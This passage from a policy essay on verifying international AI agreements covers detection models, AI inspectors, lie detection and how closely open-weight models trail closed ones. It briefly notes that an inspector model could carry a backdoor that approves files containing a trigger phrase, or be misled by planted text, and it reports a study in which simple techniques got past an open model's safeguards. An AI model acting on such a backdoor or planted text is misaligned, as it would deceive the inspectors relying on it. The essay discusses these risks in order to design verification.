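Here g is the growth rate and t is the number of years since 2025. The ceiling of 120 represents physical limits, such as the need for nuclear material. Detection rises in steps, because Allison and Herzog think governments improve it mainly after crises. It goes from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. The chance of detecting a secret programme is:

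chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance is 98 percent when evasion is 10 points behind, 55 percent when the two are level, and 12 percent when evasion is 10 points ahead. It never drops below 10 percent.

The assumed average is 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. That is the rate if ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance of trying in any year. R is the expected number of attempts that escape detection over ten years, and the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

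Allison and Herzog run the model with three speeds of AI progress. They also test a much larger detection programme, with upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and a detection chance that responds more sharply to the index. In another variation, states try up to four times as often once evasion is far ahead. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

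| AI progress | Initial doubling time of evasion | Ordinary upgrades | Large programme | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large programme, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

If progress is transformative, the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.40 with ordinary upgrades and 0.39 with the large programme, so the extra spending barely helps. If states also try more often, the figures are 1.44 and 0.90. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest early in detection, but that if AI advances very quickly, they would gain more by restricting the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

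### What the results depend on

The chance of detection drops so sharply when evasion takes the lead that the model roughly counts the years that evasion is ahead. Without the extra attempts, the expected number is about 0.045 for each of those years. With ordinary upgrades, evasion takes the lead after 6.3 years in the limited scenario, 4.4 in the disruptive one and 1.1 in the transformative one. Multiplying the years remaining after that point by 0.045 reproduces the published results almost exactly.

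The crossover date depends on starting values that Allison and Herzog chose. They report that the results are stable if the initial gap changes by up to 20 percent. But if evasion started at 10 instead of 20, the expected number in the disruptive scenario would fall from 0.26 to about 0.14.

The ceilings also largely determine the outcome. Even the large programme raises detection only to 82, while evasion rises towards 120 in every scenario. In the limited scenario, evasion would overtake the improved detectors about four months after the ten years end, so the programme's near-perfect result depends on where the calculation stops.

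The assumption that detection improves in occasional steps matters most when AI advances quickly. If detection followed the same S-curve as evasion, starting from 50 and with the same ceiling, evasion would never overtake it. In the transformative scenario, the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from 0.40 to about 0.13, and the chance of at least one would fall from 33 to 12 percent. Using the same curve for both is just as arbitrary, but it shows that the pessimistic result comes largely from assuming that AI speeds up evasion while detection improves only in steps.

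NET-VISA shows that detection can improve without a crisis. A timeline from the test-ban organisation (CTBTO, 2019) shows early development in 2012 and 2013, tests by analysts soon afterwards, and the gradual addition of new types of sensor. But the work was slow. Le Bras, who works for the organisation, wrote that NET-VISA would replace the older software once there was enough confidence in it. Ali and Alamneh, using data up to the end of 2024, were still recommending that the organisation build it into the automatic process. Improvement at that pace would not keep up with evasion that doubles every seven months.

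One of the paper's policy findings also looks doubtful. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk when AI advances fastest, but their own equation gives a reduction of only about 6 percent.

### What carries over to an agreement on AI

A secret nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium however good its AI is, whereas a secret AI project needs fewer chips each year to reach the same capability, so there might be no useful limit on evasion for a long time. But an agreement that slowed AI would also slow one of the main things helping the cheater. Allison and Herzog recommend restricting the technology when detection can't keep up, which an AI agreement would already do.

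AI projects may also leave less distinctive evidence than nuclear tests. After the first Soviet test, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes this episode and argues that AI will probably have no equivalent. A training run uses power and gives off heat, but so does any other large computing job.

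The parties under inspection may also own the best models. Anthropic could help build the American classifier because the company and the agency were on the same side. Chinese inspectors would have good reason to distrust a tool from an American developer whose data centers they were checking, and American inspectors would have the same reason to distrust a Chinese one. An inspectorate that handles secrets may also have to run its models offline, as the IAEA does with a chatbot for administrative support. If developers offer their strongest models only through their own servers, such an inspectorate would have to use weaker ones.

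Even if a detection tool works well, states accused on its evidence need to trust it. Citizen Portal quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, denying that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". He said its conclusions rest on inspectors' observations and cross-checked evidence. An AI inspectorate could let each side test the software on planted violations, and treat its flags as reasons to investigate. Allison and Herzog similarly propose a programme in which governments, inspectorates and companies develop detection tools together and regularly test new ways of evading them.

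### When better monitoring is also better spying

The political scientist Jane Vaynman summed up the transparency-security tradeoff in the title of a 2021 article on arms control, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, which Allison and Herzog cite. A state may reject a monitoring method that works too well because it could also help other states spy.

AI that searches a whole country for hidden data centers might also find hidden missiles, so governments could fear losing their nuclear deterrent. *AI and ISR*, a forum post about AI and military surveillance, argues that nuclear deterrence has depended on neither side being able to find all of the other's weapons. If AI removed that protection, governments would have a strong reason to hide more of what they do, and they could use the same measures to hide chips.

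How better AI affects an agreement depends partly on who controls the data. A government can apply it to its own satellite images without asking anyone, but it needs the other side's cooperation to get network records or training logs. Daley's concern that better analysis will make states share less therefore applies mainly to those records and logs. The concern extends to future AI, because a rival can store the data and analyse it again years later with a better model.

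### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

An AI inspector might ease that fear by examining secret material without letting the rival's officials see it. It could work like this:

1. The two governments agree on a model and a list of questions.
2. They install the model on a computer in the host country that has no connection to the outside.
3. The host loads its training records, code or research plans.
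4. The model answers each question with "yes", "no" or "can't tell".
5. Both governments receive the answers, and the host destroys the computer's memory.

A hundred answers of this kind could carry at most about 20 bytes of information, far too little to copy a model or a program. A single answer could still reveal something valuable, so the host would need to approve every question.

Inspection systems that only repeat a calculation can also keep data secret, but they can't judge a research project's purpose. A capable AI inspector might be able to judge it, which would help answer 1a3orn's objection that observing AI research isn't enough to establish what it means.

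The hardest problem is trusting the model. Whoever trained it could have taught it to approve any file that contains a certain phrase, and testing might not reveal this. Each side could supply its own model, but if the two disagreed, people would still have to decide which was right. The host could also leave out incriminating files or plant text in the others to mislead the model. Network taps and hashes could help inspectors confirm that the files match what the chips did.

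A bare verdict is also a weak basis for an accusation, because the accused state can't examine the reasoning and other governments can't check it. A January 2025 IAEA workshop with 30 outside experts concluded that AI could not replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025). AI has improved greatly since then, but participants also wanted people to stay in control of the findings, and better models don't remove that concern.

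### Lie detection

If inspectors could reliably tell when officials were lying, they could ask about hidden data centers directly. Plan A predicts that better lie detectors will help by 2040, but the older evidence is discouraging. A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo found that people without special equipment could tell lies from truth only about 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

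The National Research Council's 2003 review of the polygraph considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Even on a generous assumption about accuracy, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A more lenient test would fail only about 40 innocent people but catch only two of the spies.

AI might detect lies better by combining a person's words, voice, face and brain activity. Researchers can most easily test this on volunteers who lie about something unimportant, but such tests are a poor guide to how well it would work on trained officials protecting a state secret. The forecast for 2040 could still be right, but an agreement signed in the next few years should not depend on it.

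Even an imperfect lie detector could help expose a secret project if many people knew about it. Suppose a test is right 90 percent of the time and inspectors question 100 officials. If none of them were hiding a project, the test would wrongly flag about 10. If all 100 were hiding one, it would flag about 90, and the difference would be obvious. But if only two of them knew, it would flag about 12, which inspectors couldn't distinguish from 10.

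A government could also keep anyone who knew about the project away from the interviews. Inspectors would do best to question the few leaders who would have to know, but those leaders are the least likely to agree to a test.

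## Open-weight models and the value of verifying development

Even if inspectors knew about every training run, they might still be unable to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, because a developer can publish the finished model. Anyone can download and run the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Once such a model has a capability that an agreement forbids, a government can get that capability without training anything, so inspectors can learn little about who has it from records of who trained what.

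Downloading a model also avoids the compute needed to train it. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, gets nearly the same score on Epoch AI's capability index as Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published less than seven months later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed Moonshot's training run, and anyone who downloads the resulting model needs no training run.

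### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually state the gap in months. They look up when a closed model, one that its developer keeps on its own servers, first matched an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for major releases since 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because a month had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

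Other groups mostly find longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, which include averages across leading models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some unpublished. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI.

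| Date of estimate or release | Open models | What the tests covered | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | Several | Cyberattacks | 6–10 | AISI |
| October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | 3 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Average since January | General | 4 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4–7 | AISI |
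| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 | Barry |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 | Raschka |

These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in cyberattack skills had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's October estimate, which used different tests, is at the top of AISI's newer range. The gap grew slightly by Epoch AI's general measure. Raschka's figures go up and down, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

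### Where benchmarks mislead

How far an open model seems to lag behind closed ones can depend heavily on the tests used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can train on material that resembles a public benchmark, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. Public scores therefore tend to make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

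Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models match or beat closed ones at designing web pages. But on a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent, while the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent.

The gap between public models also leaves out closed developers' unreleased models. According to Interconnects, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally and take months to release a model, while the Chinese company Z.ai probably takes days. If a closed model existed for three months before its release, and an open model matched it two months after that, the capability took five months to spread, not two.

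On the other hand, AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it did not tune its software to get the most out of them. A gap in months also doesn't show whether a model is good enough to be useful. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by similar amounts of time, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. For a ban on a fixed capability, the important date is when an open model first reaches that capability.

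### Capability on a single graphics card

Most leading open models are too large to run on a home computer, but smaller models later reach similar performance. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

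Mozilla's comparison from September 2026 uses index points instead of months, so it doesn't show whether that delay has changed. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below.

Large open models are getting smaller too. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3, and beats it on many benchmarks. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, well below the 1,280 gigabytes that owners could keep unregistered under MIRI's proposal.

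### American companies that run Chinese models

Open models also spread through ordinary business. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint investigation, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told the investigators that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months.

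Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Both run the models on computers in the United States, so the developer has no customer records for an inspector to request. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), whose chair co-wrote the report, lists as its first finding that these models are already widely used and that much of this use is hard to track. If the US government has trouble learning which models US companies run, foreign inspectors would have more trouble.

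The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked. They warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). That makes a ban on using open models harder to agree on each year.

### The period before wide availability

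Even if a capability will eventually reach everyone, it takes time to spread. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between when a large developer discovers a capability and when many others gain it. They argue that developers should use this period to warn governments, and governments should use it to assess the risks and get defences in place.

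Researchers call this kind of preparation societal adaptation. It is meant to reduce the harm a capability causes once people have it, for example by fixing vulnerable software or training hospital staff to recognise an unusual outbreak.

A recent case shows how the period can work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this model was also strong at building complete attacks. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work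 for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite CAISI's judgement that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model for cyberattacks.

The defenders had a head start of about four months, but it helped only where repairs reached users in time. After finding a flaw, someone has to write a repair and get it onto users' machines. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

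The end of the period is also hard to predict. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 test problems, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 came out the next month.

### What verification could add

Verification could start the preparation earlier. Let W be the number of months between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, D the months that defenders need, and L the months before they learn that the capability exists. If defenders begin as soon as they know, the time during which people are exposed is:

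exposed time = D − (W − L), or zero if that is negative

Suppose W is 7 months and D is 8 months. If defenders learn of the capability at once, people are exposed for one month. If defenders learn of it only when the developer releases a product three months later, people are exposed for four months. No public measure of the gap between open and closed models includes those three months, and a government would need access to the developer's work to make use of that time.

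Anthropic gave its warning voluntarily, but an agreement could require every frontier developer to give one, including those in a rival country. Verification would let each side check that the other was not keeping a dangerous model to itself.

One of Baker and colleagues' example rules for large projects would require developers to test whether a new frontier model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it at scale. Combined with the preparation that Heim and Pilz recommend, this gives verification the limited but useful purpose of watching the frontier closely enough that defences are ready before others catch up.

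That purpose depends on defences being possible, and more warning is of limited use without a plan for responding to it. For capabilities that greatly favour the attacker, as some in biotechnology may, Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare ways to delay their spread, including tighter control of access to compute.

### The objection that verifying development is pointless

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the effort is misplaced. Building a verification system for training would take years, expose secrets and cost a lot of money. It would assure a state that its rival had not trained a forbidden model. But if any developer outside the agreement published a comparable model, the rival could have it a few months later anyway, and so could criminals and every other government. The sceptic would spend the money on defences instead.

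This objection is strong against a ban on a fixed capability, because a single release defeats the ban. It is weaker against an agreement that preserves a lead, because a published model gives everyone the same starting point and the declared developers stay ahead. Supporters of verification have three replies, each valid only under certain conditions.

#### Large-scale use still needs many chips

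Even if a model were free, a government that wanted to use it to automate its weapons research or replace much of its workforce would need large data centers to run enough copies. Large data centers are the easiest sites for satellites to find. The chips are also unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

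But some harms need very little computing. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each. At the rental price mentioned earlier, that pays for roughly 20 hours on one server with eight B200s. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so the same attack might cost $10 to $40 two years from now.

The number of chips needed for large-scale uses also falls, though more slowly. If better algorithms keep cutting running costs about threefold a year, a use that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the smallest site that analysts can recognise from space, and about 1,200 in four. Counting chips can therefore limit, for some time, how much a state does with a downloaded model, but it can't prevent a single attack.

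#### The most capable models may stay closed

According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 were all closed. Developers of the strongest models may have good commercial and security reasons to keep them closed. If nobody ever published a model with the forbidden capability, inspectors would only have to worry about someone training or stealing one.

So far, though, open developers have caught up within months, and they include American companies such as Amazon. If the leading developers stopped, open developers might slow down too, depending on how they make progress. The House committee chairs say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, open developers would have little left to copy soon after the leaders stopped. Interconnects disagrees and attributes Z.ai's success mainly to the company's skill and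 fast releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with much more reinforcement learning, and Interconnects argues that a company can't simply copy the training tasks and infrastructure this requires.

If Interconnects is right, the reply is an argument for verifying more development, because a pause that covered only closed developers would leave open ones free to pass them. An agreement would have to cover both, and inspectors would have to check the training runs of companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot as carefully as those of OpenAI.

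#### An agreement could cover release itself

States could agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model above a certain level of capability, or that developers must wait to publish them until defences are ready. Violations would be easy to notice, since a public release is useful only if people can find it. Such an agreement would also need few parties for now, because the United States and China could cover most of the leading developers of open-weight models between them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

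Z.ai has already tried a mild version of this with GLM-5.3. It let selected security partners test the model first, planned to open its paid service next, and announced that the weights would follow about two weeks later. Two weeks is short when defenders need months, but a treaty could set a longer wait.

Neither government seems close to such a rule. The House committee chairs describe open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. As of August, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

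A ban would also have drawbacks. AISI uses open models for some of its safety research, and companies can run them without sending private data to anyone. Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive thinks the same tools can stop millions of other attacks. A critic quoted in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

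Enforcement would have a weakness too, because inspectors would notice a release only after it happened, and a government could leak a model anonymously and blame thieves. To prevent a release, inspectors would have to know about the model and test it beforehand, which again requires verifying development.

### Nobody can recall published weights

When the developer of a closed model discovers a problem, it can add safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that these options are permanently lost once the weights are public, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. A state that publishes a model therefore can't undo it, unlike a state that exceeds a missile limit, which can later destroy the extra missiles.

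An agreement therefore can't undo the release of any capability that developers have published before it takes effect. Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous capability in January 2028, and open models trail by four to eight months. A rule against releasing open models with that capability would have to be in force by May 2028 to be safe, and by September it would probably be too late. If negotiators waited for the first serious incident involving an open model, they would be too late to prevent the release of that capability.

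Delaying an agreement also gives a later cheater a better starting point. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and had turned the same base model into GLM-5.3 by August. A cheater could likewise start with the best open model available when the agreement was signed and do only the remaining training in secret. Negotiators would have to set the compute limit low enough to catch that additional training, which may take far fewer chips than training a model from scratch.
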